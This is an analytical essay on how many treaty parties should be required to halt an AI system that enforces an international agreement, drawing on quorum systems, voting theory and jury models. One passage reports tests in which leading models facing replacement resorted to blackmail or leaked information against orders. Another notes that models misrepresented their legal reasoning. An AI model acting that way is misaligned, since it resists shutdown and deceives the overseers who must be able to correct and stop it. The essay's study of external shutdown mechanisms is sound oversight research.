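# Shutdown thresholds and shared keys for an AI system that enforces a treaty

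## What a treaty-enforcing AI is and what its shutdown rule decides

A treaty enforcer is an AI system, or a set of automated rules, that detects breaches of an international agreement and acts on them. The parties are the states or blocs that the agreement binds and that have a say in stopping the enforcer. No state has given such a system the job of enforcing a treaty. The idea exists in research proposals, many of which concern treaties about AI itself. A typical rule would cap the computing power a party may use to train a model, and the enforcer would block or punish training runs above the cap. Any such system also needs a shutdown rule, which sets how many parties must agree before the enforcer stops.

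At present, governments enforce treaties themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports on compliance and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions for violations. Members can still resist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, that not all states recognised the withdrawal, and that its legal status remains in dispute. Some proposed AI treaties would also leave enforcement to governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text with no official standing, has the parties implement and verify the agreement themselves. Its Director-General answers to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which can recall him or her, a familiar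 remedy when an official goes wrong.

### Why hand the job to a machine

States that compete over AI are reluctant to restrain themselves without assurance that their rivals will do the same, but thoroughly inspecting a rival's laboratories would expose its secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that a trusted inspector could solve this by looking at everything and reporting only whether each side had complied, but they think it would be extremely difficult to find one whom all the major powers would trust. A device with a public design that every party can audit might serve as the inspector instead. Automatic enforcement would also work on actors that threats don't deter, such as terrorist groups indifferent to punishment and states strong enough to resist it.

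Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, suggest that AI systems could make states' promises more credible. Suppose that the leading AI state promises to share its gains with a state that has fallen behind. The second state has little reason to believe this, since the leader could break the promise once its advantage had grown large enough. The promise is more credible if the leader's own AI systems would carry it out even if the leader later wanted to break it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, go further and suggest that rivals who can agree on a compromise might jointly design AI systems that embody it, then give those systems the means to enforce it, including military means. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to produce and enforce law, though he writes about the legal order as a whole rather than treaties.

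Apart from less intrusive inspection, these attractions all arise because a party that regrets the bargain cannot get out of it on its own. This also makes a faulty enforcer hard to stop, so the shutdown rule is part of the bargain itself, and negotiators could not sensibly leave it to the engineers.

### Two designs

Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss AI agents that states would deploy for military, economic or intelligence work. These systems pursue goals on their own over many steps. A treaty-following agent obeys the state that runs it unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty. They sketch how such an agent might work with existing methods. Before it accepts a goal or takes an action, the agent writes out its reasoning to look for possible treaty problems, identify the relevant provision and work through the plausible readings. If the text does not settle the matter, the agent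 consults other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely the action is to count as a breach, and proceeds only if that likelihood is within the level of legal risk the treaty accepts.

An agent like this polices only its own state, but it still qualifies as a treaty enforcer because it detects a prospective breach and refuses to carry it out. It is less clear whether agents can do this well enough. AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup moot court, a student competition in international law, received average to superior scores and a few near-perfect ones, but the judges found their substantive analysis deficient. Maas and Olasunkanmi considered the agents available when they wrote *Treaty-Following AI* too brittle and unreliable for direct use, and aimed the paper at more capable successors. They leave open when and how such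 a treaty should let a state withdraw.

The other design puts the rules into hardware. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all data passing in or out. Software on the second processor could then block any computation that breaks a ruleset. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a treaty might use such chips, for instance to block the training of any model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. The chips would accept a new ruleset only with cryptographic signatures from all, or some large fraction, of the participating states, so no government could change or drop the rules by itself. A state with its own chip industry could still leave the treaty gradually by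 making chips without the mechanism, but the other states would have time to react.

Nobody has built this system either. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they grant that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie also warn that one state might secretly find a way around the rules on its own chips and then withhold its signature from every proposed change. That state alone would be free of the rules, and the others could not release themselves. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could make such agreements unacceptable to many key states.

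### Why there has to be a way to stop it

Governments that go wrong have tended to end eventually. Finnveden and colleagues list the usual causes: foreign powers intervene, leaders age and die, new technology changes what people value, and the people a regime relies on turn against it. They argue that an AI-run institution could avoid all of these.

The argument assumes artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution using such AI could store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, so that the goals would not decay. It could keep the systems that act on those goals faithful to them by testing the systems heavily, resetting them to earlier states and having them supervise one another. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers had set the institution up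 and given it the power to defend itself, no outsider could dislodge it. It could then pursue its goals "until an external source stops them", or until the goals themselves implied that it should stop. One example of such a goal is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is a clear case of treaty enforcement.

These claims are about what is feasible, with little about what is likely, and the step about faithfulness is held with less confidence than the other two. But even a reader who rejects the full argument has reason to want an off switch, because a much cruder enforcer would need one too. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip may be unable to tell a dangerous computation from a harmless one, because the danger often depends on how someone later uses the result. Outsiders can hijack AI agents with hostile inputs. Maas and Olasunkanmi also report tests in which leading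 models, facing replacement, resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. This is a reason to worry about any shutdown plan that relies on the enforcer's cooperation. Problems with a crude enforcer are more likely, though those with a capable one would be more serious, and both kinds of enforcer need a shutdown mechanism that works from outside.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a possible remedy in passing. They think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting. A shutdown rule for a treaty enforcer would be one such source. The parties would still have to decide whose endorsement counts and how much of it a shutdown requires.

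### Who may order the stop

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) considered a single powerful AI system that serves a committee or some other diverse group. They wanted its overseers to keep a way of shutting it down when ordinary instructions fail. They left open who should be able to order a shutdown, writing that perhaps some systems should require full consensus among the overseers, while others should perhaps allow any one overseer to order it alone.

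Critch and Krueger name two dangers, and both are reasons not to make shutdown too easy. Stakeholders who share control might shut a system down so often that it becomes useless, particularly when they doubt or disagree about whether it is working correctly. And if a society depends on a system, the threat to shut it down is a weapon. Critch and Krueger would therefore give access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would allow that access to be revoked if abuse is suspected.

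On the other side, they support shared control in general by comparing it to a hiring committee, which will typically reject a candidate if a single member objects strongly enough, since the objection may point to a problem that the whole company would face. The analogy fits treaties poorly because a state that the enforcer has just sanctioned is itself one of the parties, as if the candidate sat on the hiring committee. The other parties learn very little from that state's objection.

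Familiar shutdown arrangements also do not carry over directly to a treaty-enforcing AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026) tabulates provisions for halting AI systems in national laws and international instruments, along with who may order the halt. Some entries give that power to the developer and provider or to a competent state authority. Others leave it to the organisations that build and run the system, with no external authority. None of these arrangements involves several governments that share one system and disagree about it.

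Arms treaties typically let each government withdraw on its own. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts, allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. When one state leaves a treaty with many members, the others can carry on without it, but if one state switches off a shared enforcer, enforcement ends for all of them.

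### A disputed sanction

Suppose that five states agree to cap the size of AI training runs and set up an enforcer that can disable the chips of any party that exceeds the cap. The enforcer disables the largest data centre in State A. State A says that this is a malfunction and that a software error made the data centre's climate simulation look like a forbidden training run. It asks the other four states to help stop the enforcer before the same error affects them.

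State A would say this whether or not it had broken the treaty, so the statement gives the other four almost no evidence, and they may have trouble finding anything better. The chips that Petrie and colleagues describe protect secrets by releasing only summary claims, for example that a model used less than a given amount of computation, so they may withhold the detail that would settle this dispute. The enforcer's own account of its reasoning is doubtful evidence too. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models questions about customary international law. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached those answers, it emerged that they had not applied the method. They had relied on a general literature search that included the wrong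 kinds of source.

The four states have to decide anyway. State A wants them to issue a halt order, which is an authenticated instruction to stop the enforcer, approved under the treaty's rule. The halt threshold, q, is the number of the treaty's n parties that must approve the order. In this example, n is 5. If the parties stop the enforcer when it was right about State A, they have made a wrongful halt, which lets a violator escape and leaves nothing to check the other four states. If the enforcer was faulty and too few parties approve the order, the result is a failed halt. State A then bears an undeserved sanction, and the fault continues and may affect another party.

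With q at 1, State A can sign the order itself and end enforcement the same day, regardless of who was right. With q at 5, State A needs all four of the other states to sign. Any one of them can keep the enforcer running because it doubts State A's account, profits from a rival's idle chips, or has lost its signing key. With q at 3, a guilty State A needs only two allies to end enforcement, while three reluctant states can keep an innocent State A under sanction. Requiring more signatures makes a wrongful shutdown harder to arrange, but it also makes a justified shutdown more likely to fail.

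## The lowest and highest workable thresholds

The right q for the five states depends on how many of them would sign for State A if it were guilty, and how many would refuse to sign if it were innocent. If negotiators can put an upper limit on each number, they can find the workable thresholds with simple arithmetic.

Let a be the maximum number of bad-faith signers, meaning parties that would sign a wrongful halt order. These include the violator, any allies that would back it regardless of the facts, and any parties whose signing keys have been stolen. Let b be the maximum number of holdouts, meaning parties that would fail to sign a justified halt order, for whatever reason.

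Since q signatures stop the enforcer, a bad-faith signers can stop a working enforcer on their own whenever a is at least q. The threshold therefore has to be higher than a:

q ≥ a + 1

Now suppose that the enforcer really is faulty. If b parties hold out, only n − b are left to sign, and the order succeeds only if that is enough:

q ≤ n − b

The blocking number, n − q + 1, is the smallest number of refusals that defeats a halt order. If a treaty with 15 parties requires 11 signatures, the blocking number is 5, because five refusals leave only ten parties to sign. The upper limit on q is equivalent to requiring that the blocking number be larger than b, which ensures that a justified halt order passes.

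A threshold can satisfy both limits only if a + 1 is no larger than n − b, which means a + b must be less than n. If a + b is n or more, the negotiators need to change something other than the threshold.

Suppose a treaty has 15 parties with one vote each, and the negotiators expect at most five bad-faith signers and at most four holdouts. The threshold can then be any number from 6 to 11. A four-fifths rule requires 12 signatures, one more than the maximum. Its blocking number is 4, so the four holdouts can keep a faulty enforcer running. If the negotiators instead fear eight bad-faith signers and seven holdouts, no threshold works, because it would have to be at least 9 and at most 8.

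The same arithmetic applies to the two extreme rules that Critch and Krueger left open. Letting any one party order a shutdown works only if a is zero, and requiring full consensus works only if b is zero. Neither assumption is safe to make about a group of rival states.

Thresholds from 6 to 11 leave different amounts of room for error in the estimates of bad-faith signers and holdouts. With q at 6, a sixth bad-faith signer could end enforcement, though the treaty could survive nine holdouts. With q at 11, it could survive ten bad-faith signers but only the four expected holdouts. A threshold of 8 leaves room for two extra bad-faith signers and three extra holdouts. Both limits also assume that every other party judges the facts correctly, which even honest parties will sometimes fail to do.

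### Why the same party can count twice

The sum a + b can reach n because a and b describe different occasions, and the same party can be too willing to sign on one and too reluctant on the other. Suppose that State B is an ally of State A and a rival of State C. If the enforcer rightly sanctions State A, State B signs the halt order anyway. If the enforcer wrongly sanctions State C, State B refuses to sign because it is happy for its rival's chips to stay off. State B's behaviour is consistent, yet it counts towards both a and b.

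The opening dispute among five states can have this problem. If a guilty State A could find two allies, a is 3. If an innocent State A could face three reluctant states, b is also 3. The threshold would then have to be at least 4 and at most 2, which is impossible, so replacing the threshold of 3 in that example with another number would not fix the problem.

If the same f parties might sign wrongly on one occasion and refuse wrongly on another, a and b both equal f, and a workable threshold exists only if f is less than half of n. With 15 parties, f can be at most seven, and when it is seven the only workable threshold is 8, a simple majority.

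The estimate of a should also count only the largest group that would act together on a single occasion. Suppose that the 15 parties include two mutually hostile blocs, one of five and one of four, and that each bloc would sign a wrongful order to rescue its own members. Then a is 5 rather than 9, because the two blocs would not sign the same wrongful order. Blocs can merge, though, and a treaty meant to last for decades should allow for that.

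### Testing the usual majorities

Treaty drafters tend to use familiar fractions. With 15 parties, a simple majority is 8 signatures, two-thirds is 10, three-quarters rounds up to 12, and unanimity is 15. The table shows whether each rule works under several estimates of a and b and, if it doesn't, whether it would allow a wrongful halt or a failed halt.

| Bad-faith signers (a) | Holdouts (b) | Workable thresholds | Simple majority (8) | Two-thirds (10) | Three-quarters (12) | Unanimity (15) |
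|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 to 12 | works | works | works | failed |
| 5 | 4 | 6 to 11 | works | works | failed | failed |
| 7 | 7 | 8 only | works | failed | failed | failed |
| 9 | 2 | 10 to 13 | wrongful | works | works | failed |
| 11 | 3 | 12 only | wrongful | wrongful | works | failed |
| 14 | 0 | 15 only | wrongful | wrongful | wrongful | works |
| 8 | 7 | none | wrongful | failed | failed | failed |

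Unanimity fails in every row except the one where the negotiators assume that no party will ever lose a key, be deceived or bear a grudge. A simple majority works well unless about half of the parties might join a wrongful order. Two-thirds suits a treaty whose parties worry more about collusion than about obstruction. No threshold is stronger than another overall, because a threshold of q out of n parties tolerates up to q − 1 bad-faith signers and up to n − q holdouts, and these always add up to n − 1.

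Rounding matters in a group this small. Three-quarters of 15 is 11.25, so a three-quarters rule requires 12 signatures, the same as a four-fifths rule, and it fails in the running example where 11 would have worked. Drafters of a treaty with few parties do better to choose the number of signatures first and then word the rule to match.

A fixed number can also fail when parties leave. Suppose the treaty fixes q at 10 and two reliable parties withdraw from the 15. The estimates of a and b stay at 5 and 4, but the upper limit falls from 11 to 9, so the four holdouts can now block a justified halt. A two-thirds rule would still work, because its requirement would drop to nine signatures. If six reliable parties withdraw, nine remain, a + b equals n, and no rule works. The reliable parties may well leave first, if they are the ones who find the treaty a burden without a benefit.

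### What carries over from distributed computing

Computer scientists were studying a similar problem well before anyone proposed treaty enforcers. A service that keeps copies of its data on many servers must keep working when some of them break or are taken over by an attacker. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) worked out how many servers must take part in each operation. A quorum is a set of servers large enough to act for the whole service. A server with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending false information. The largest number of servers that might be faulty at once is called f.

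Both limits on the halt threshold resemble conditions in that paper. If someone reading the data accepts a value only when at least f + 1 servers report it, at least one correct server must have reported it, because at most f are faulty. The same reasoning gives q ≥ a + 1. Malkhi and Reiter also require that, whichever servers fail, some quorum contains none of them. If every quorum has q members, q can be at most n − f, which is the counterpart of q ≤ n − b.

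Their systems nonetheless tolerate fewer faults than a halt rule does. They need n to be more than 3f with digitally signed data and more than 4f without signatures. A group of 15 servers can thus tolerate four faulty members with signatures and three without, whereas a majority halt rule tolerates seven unreliable parties. The limits differ because a data service has to keep its successive operations consistent, while a halt order only has to collect enough signatures once. Anyone reading the data must reach at least one correct server that took part in the last update, so any two quorums have to overlap in more than f servers.

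That advantage disappears if the parties can also issue an order that contradicts a halt, such as an instruction to keep running. In the earlier example of 15 parties and five bad-faith signers, if both orders need eight signatures, the five could sign a halt order with three honest parties who believe the enforcer is faulty, then sign a contrary order with three other honest parties who believe it works. Both orders would be valid, and different parts of the enforcer might obey different ones. To prevent this, any two groups of q parties must share at least one honest member, which means that 2q − n must be larger than a. In this example, q must be at least 11. Four holdouts also cap it at 11, so only one of the six workable thresholds remains.

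Later work in this field also separates the two kinds of failure, much as a and b do. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) considers servers that try to make the system contradict itself but not to stop it. One of its examples, with quorums of 70 and 80 per cent, tolerates 20 per cent of the servers doing anything at all, plus another 30 per cent that attack only consistency. The servers that may do anything count towards both limits, as State B does.

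The comparison between states and servers has limits, though. A server is correct if it follows its specification, which an engineer can in principle check. A state deciding whether to believe State A has no specification to follow, and even afterwards the parties may not agree on who signed in bad faith.

The quorum results take the limit on faults as given and choose a quorum size to suit it. In a treaty, a may depend on q. If the threshold is 6 and a violator already has five signatures, including its own, it has a strong incentive to get a sixth and will offer trade deals or weapons, or make threats, to do so. Malkhi and Reiter noticed a version of this problem. A system that reveals which failures it can survive also reveals which it cannot, and this helps an attacker plan. They propose quorums that hide this information from the system's users, which requires n to be at least 5f. A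 treaty can hardly hide its voting rule from the parties that have to follow it. Negotiators should therefore ask how many signatures a determined violator could acquire, which may be more than its current friends would provide.

Allied parties may act together, which makes a threshold harder to set. Malkhi and Reiter start from a list of sets of servers that might fail together, for example because one organisation runs all the servers in a set, rather than assuming that all groups of f servers are equally likely to fail. With signed data, a suitable quorum system exists as long as no three sets on the list together include every server. The corresponding test for a halt rule is looser. It requires that no possible group of bad-faith signers, combined with any possible group of holdouts, includes every party.

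A treaty that uses such a list can sometimes work where every plain count fails. In the earlier case of eight bad-faith signers and seven holdouts, if all of them would come from one known bloc of eight states, the treaty could require four signatures from the seven states outside the bloc. The bloc could then neither end enforcement by itself nor keep a faulty enforcer running by refusing to sign. But the signatures of those eight states would never count, and I doubt that many foreign ministries would accept this.

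A list of blocs written into the treaty could go out of date. A treaty that names the blocs of 2026 may offer no protection against those of 2046, and the states that have changed sides would have to agree to the new list. The parties might also disagree about the original list. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) extends quorum systems to members that hold different views about who might fail, and *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) lets each member choose a quorum system to suit its own view. Neither helps much with a shared enforcer, because it cannot be off for one party and on for another. If one camp insists on planning for eight bad-faith signers and another for seven holdouts, no single threshold can satisfy both, even if both camps are wrong.

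### The rule for changing the rule

So far q has been fixed, but parties can change it by amending the treaty. Suppose that 11 of the 15 parties must approve a halt, while any eight can amend the treaty. Eight parties that want to stop the enforcer can first vote to lower q to 8 and then sign the halt order, so the halt threshold is 8 in practice. If the negotiators chose 11 because they feared that nine parties might sign in bad faith, the higher threshold doesn't protect them, because those nine have enough votes to lower it.

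Until 2000, school bond and tax measures in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent, which was below both the old requirement and the new one.

The example comes from *Choosing How to Choose*, where Barberà and Jackson (2004) study which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to keep them. They call a rule self-stable if voters using it would not replace it with another. For instance, a rule that requires q votes for any change, including a change to the rule itself, is self-stable if fewer than q voters prefer any given alternative to it.

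One of their arguments applies directly to a dispute like State A's. Suppose that an amendment needs the same q votes as a halt, and that the parties already know which side they are on. If at least q parties want to halt, they can do so without changing the rule. If fewer than q do, they don't have the votes to lower the threshold either, so nobody gains from amending it during a dispute. This no longer holds if an amendment needs fewer votes than a halt, so lowering q should require at least q parties.

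Raising q needs a safeguard too, because a group that profits from a faulty enforcer could push the threshold up to 15 and then refuse to sign. The number of parties needed to raise the threshold should therefore be larger than b.

Votes held between disputes are harder to predict. In Barberà and Jackson's model, each voter knows only how likely it is to want change when the next question arises. A voter more likely than the others to want change prefers a low threshold, and one less likely prefers a high threshold. For a treaty, "change" would mean halting the enforcer. Parties that expect to be sanctioned would like halting to be easy, and parties that rely on the enforcer to restrain their neighbours would like it to be hard.

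These preferences can leave a treaty with no stable threshold. One of Barberà and Jackson's examples has five voters. Three have a one-half chance of wanting change, and the other two have chances of three-eighths and three-sixteenths. If changing the threshold takes the same number of votes as any other change, three voters would lower it from 3 to 2, and two would then raise it back to 3. A five-state treaty with such members might keep switching between the two thresholds.

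A separate and higher amendment rule usually helps, but one that seems reasonable can still fail. In another example, 11 of 16 voters are almost certain to want change and the other five are almost certain not to. Ordinary decisions need a majority of nine votes, and amendments need two-thirds, which is 11 votes. The 11 voters who expect to want change would all prefer a threshold of six for ordinary decisions, and they have exactly enough votes to move the threshold towards it. If amendments needed 12 votes, they could not lower the threshold on their own.

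Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for changing the rule, is self-stable whatever the voters' chances of wanting change. With an odd number of voters, the approval of all but one is enough to change the rule. The 15-party treaty could therefore require eight signatures to halt the system and 14 to amend that rule.

I would not take this as a recommendation of majority halt rules. In the model, losing a vote is equally bad in either direction, and Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that this assumption matters. A party that considers a wrongful halt far worse than a failed one could reasonably prefer a high threshold even if it expects to be an average member. The model also has a fixed membership and treats voters' eventual positions as independent, although allies' positions are not. It does establish that negotiators cannot choose an amendment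 rule by its reputation and have to count the parties likely to want q moved.

Making amendment nearly impossible also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the first estimate of a or b is wrong, the parties will need to change q, and under unanimity any one of them can refuse. A state that has secretly escaped the rules on its own chips, the case that worried Aarne and Petrie, would want to block the change.

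A very demanding amendment rule may also lead the parties to bypass it. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, could be amended only if all 13 states agreed. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, notes that the Articles were soon replaced by a constitution that needed the support of only nine. He also doubts that a separate amendment rule protects much by itself, because those who win ordinary votes control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule "a dead letter".

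If eight parties can cut off the money for a treaty enforcer's data centres, they can stop it without the 11 signatures that a halt order requires. Control over membership can also undermine the threshold. Suppose that the 15 parties fix q at 8 to guard against five bad-faith signers, but fewer than eight parties can admit new members. A violator's friends could bring in three more friends, raising the number of bad-faith signers to eight, enough to issue a halt order under the same rule. Decisions about money and membership therefore need at least as many approvals as a halt order.

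## Setting the threshold when parties can misjudge a fault

A treaty with 15 parties, five possible bad-faith signers and four possible holdouts can use any threshold from 6 to 11 if every other party judges the facts correctly. But even honest governments would sometimes get the facts wrong. They might mistake an unusual but correct sanction for a malfunction, or miss a real fault because the evidence is thin. A vote to halt is therefore only evidence of a fault, and negotiators have to decide how much evidence is enough.

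The mathematics of pooling fallible votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to voters who err independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. A majority of such voters is more reliable than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each of 15 parties is right 70 per cent of the time, a simple majority is right 95 per cent of the time.

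Simple majority is the best rule when the system is as likely to be faulty as not before the vote, and a wrongful shutdown would do as much harm as failing to shut down a faulty system. Neither condition is likely to hold for an AI that enforces a treaty. One hopes it is seldom faulty, and the two mistakes do quite different kinds of damage.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability, before anyone votes, that the enforcer is faulty. Let c be each party's accuracy, the probability that it votes correctly whether or not the enforcer is faulty. Let F be the harm from a wrongful halt and M the harm from a failed one. For now, we assume that all parties agree on the size of these harms and that one party's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

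Suppose that k of the n parties vote to halt. If the enforcer is faulty, those k are right and the other n − k are wrong, so this pattern of votes has probability c^k (1 − c)^(n − k). If the enforcer works, the k are wrong and the rest are right, and the probability is (1 − c)^k c^(n − k). Halting is the better choice when

pM × c^k (1 − c)^(n − k) ≥ (1 − p)F × (1 − c)^k c^(n − k)

The left side measures the expected cost of leaving a faulty enforcer running, and the right side the expected cost of stopping one that works. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the rule:

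k ≥ n/2 + ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)] / (2 ln[c / (1 − c)])

The halt threshold is the smallest whole number that satisfies this condition. The first term is half the number of parties. The second term raises the threshold when faults are rare or wrongful halts are very harmful, and lowers it when failed halts are harmful enough to outweigh both. The more accurate the parties are, the closer the second term is to zero, because each vote is stronger evidence.

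The result belongs to a line of work in economics. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) shows that when people want the same thing but differ in their ability to identify it, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best supermajority from the group's size, its members' ability and its initial bias towards the status quo. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalises the earlier results. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives a version with unequal costs, in which accuracy can vary with the voter and with which answer is true. This version reduces to the rule above when every accuracy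 is the same.

### Fifteen parties

Suppose 15 parties are each right 70 per cent of the time and the chance of a fault is 2 per cent. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to fail to halt a faulty system than to halt a working one.

| Cost of a failed halt | Formula gives | Threshold | Chance of halting a working enforcer | Chance of failing to halt a faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = F | 9.80 | 10 | 0.4% | 27.8% |
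| M = 20F | 8.03 | 9 | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| M = 1000F | 5.72 | 6 | 27.8% | 0.4% |

Even when the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is above a simple majority, because faults are rare. A fault is 59 per cent likely when there are ten votes to halt, but only 21 per cent likely when there are nine. With M at 20F, the parties would halt on nine votes even though the enforcer is probably working, which is reasonable if failing to halt a faulty enforcer is 20 times as bad as halting a working one.

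The threshold in the last row is harder to accept. It requires a halt when six parties vote for one, even though the other nine think the enforcer works and the chance of a fault is about one in 600. Under this threshold, more than a quarter of votes on a working enforcer would shut it down. Negotiators who find that intolerable must think a failed halt is less than a thousand times worse than a wrongful one.

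The parties don't need precise values for M and F. With these accuracies, M has to grow by a factor of about 5.4 to lower the best threshold by one. A threshold of 9 is best when M is between roughly 4F and 21F, and 8 is best from there to about 114F. When M is 20F, the expected cost of the two thresholds differs by only about 2 per cent. Raising the prior chance of a fault from 2 to 10 per cent also lowers the best threshold only from 9 to 8.

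Accuracy has more effect when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other or when faults are rare. If the parties are right only 60 per cent of the time, the three thresholds in the table become 13, 9 and 4. At 90 per cent, they become 9, 8 and 7, which are within the range that can also withstand bad-faith signers and holdouts. If accuracy is 55 per cent and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the formula gives a number above 15, so even a unanimous vote would not justify a halt.

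Parties may also avoid some errors more easily than others. Suppose they recognise a working enforcer 90 per cent of the time but spot a fault only half the time. With M at 20F, the best threshold is 5, because false alarms are so rare that five alarms are strong evidence of a fault. This threshold would halt a working enforcer in 1.3 per cent of votes and miss 5.9 per cent of faults, but five bad-faith signers could meet it without help from an honest party.

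### Parties that always vote the same way

If five of the 15 parties vote to halt regardless of the evidence, only the other ten votes are evidence about the enforcer. With M at 20F, six of those ten must be votes to halt before a halt is worthwhile. Adding the five automatic votes gives a threshold of 11, up from 9.

With a threshold of 11, the parties would halt a working enforcer 4.7 per cent of the time and fail to halt a faulty one 15 per cent of the time. If the treaty kept the threshold at 9, four mistaken parties among the ten honest ones would be enough to halt a working enforcer, and the rate of wrongful halts would rise from 1.5 to 35 per cent.

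Each party that always signs adds half a vote to the formula's result before rounding, and each party that never signs subtracts half a vote. If four parties also refuse every halt order, the best threshold comes back down to 9. A threshold of 11 would still be within the workable range, but all six remaining parties would have to recognise the fault, which happens only 12 per cent of the time at 70 per cent accuracy. At the edge of the workable range, one honest mistake can produce the wrong outcome, so a threshold there is a poor choice unless the parties are very accurate.

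### Signing against one's own judgement

The formula also relies on honest parties voting according to their own evidence, which a party that cares about the result might not do. Its vote changes the outcome only when the order is exactly one signature short, so it should consider what it would believe in that case. Under a unanimity rule, that means the other 14 parties have all signed. A government whose own experts think the enforcer is working properly could reasonably conclude that the other 14 are more likely to be right, and sign.

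Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out what happens if every juror thinks this way. Under a unanimity rule, some jurors who believe the defendant is innocent vote to convict, because their vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict. Each guilty vote is then weaker evidence of guilt, since the juror who cast it may believe the defendant is innocent. The unanimity rule can produce high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury gets larger. If conviction instead requires a fixed fraction of the votes short of unanimity, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the jury grows.

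Their model can be applied to the 15 parties, with M at 20F and unanimity required for a halt. In equilibrium, where no party can do better by changing only its own voting strategy, a party that sees a fault always signs, and one that sees no fault still signs 73 per cent of the time. The parties halt a working enforcer in 4.4 per cent of votes and fail to halt a faulty one in 72 per cent. Honest voting with a threshold of 9 has much lower error rates, at 1.5 and 13.1 per cent respectively. With five parties, unanimity would produce wrongful halts 3.5 per cent of the time, so adding ten parties makes this error more common.

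If all 15 parties voted honestly under unanimity, only about one vote in 70 million would lead to a wrongful halt, but only about one in 200 attempts at a justified halt would succeed. Strategic voting makes unanimity better at stopping a faulty enforcer, but it removes the protection against wrongful halts that was the reason for choosing unanimity.

A well-chosen threshold removes the temptation to vote against one's own evidence. As Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich recount, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that when all voters are equally able, honest voting is rational if and only if the rule is the best one for honest voters. With a threshold of 9, a party that sees no fault can affect the result only if exactly eight others sign. Eight signs of a fault among 15 parties are not quite enough to justify a halt, so the party follows its own evidence and refuses to sign. If cautious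 negotiators chose 12 instead, the same party's signature would matter only if 11 others had signed. That would be ample evidence of a fault, so the party would sign despite seeing none, which would partly undo the extra caution.

Unequal ability complicates this. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that if each vote counts equally and the threshold is not the best available, at least one of the least able voters could improve the result by departing from its own judgement. This can happen even with the best threshold. In one of their examples, a committee has two members, an expert who is always right and a colleague who is nearly always right. If they disagree, the committee chooses whichever answer was more likely beforehand. The colleague can guarantee a correct result by always voting for the less likely answer, because the committee's decision then always matches the expert's vote.

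A state without a strong technical agency could sign every halt order, trusting better-equipped states to refuse the bad ones. Its voting record would look the same as that of a state signing in bad faith.

### Talking first, and what happens in the laboratory

A jury that cannot agree may end in a mistrial instead of an acquittal, and jurors talk before they vote. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (1997) added these features to the model separately, allowing only limited communication among jurors. In each case, he found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly in these equilibria, unanimity is better than any other voting rule at avoiding errors and gives a higher expected benefit.

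The mistrial reply assumes that jurors must agree unanimously to acquit as well as to convict. A single vote then also matters when everyone else wants to acquit, so a juror can't reason only about the case in which all the others think the defendant guilty. Halt votes have no matching requirement for dismissal, and the enforcer keeps running whenever a halt order gets too few votes. A treaty could come closer to the jury rule by also requiring broad agreement to dismiss a complaint, with a new inquiry whenever neither side has enough votes.

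Communication carries over better, but only among parties that want the same thing. If the 15 parties honestly report their findings in a straw poll, they can all agree to sign whenever at least nine have found a fault. They then get the error rates of a threshold of 9 even if the treaty requires 15 signatures. But the state under sanction would report a fault whether or not it had found one. A state that relies on the enforcer to restrain its neighbour also has a reason to play down its experts' findings, because it fears a wrongful halt more than the others do. Discussion is least reliable in a dispute like State A's, where the parties' interests are furthest apart.

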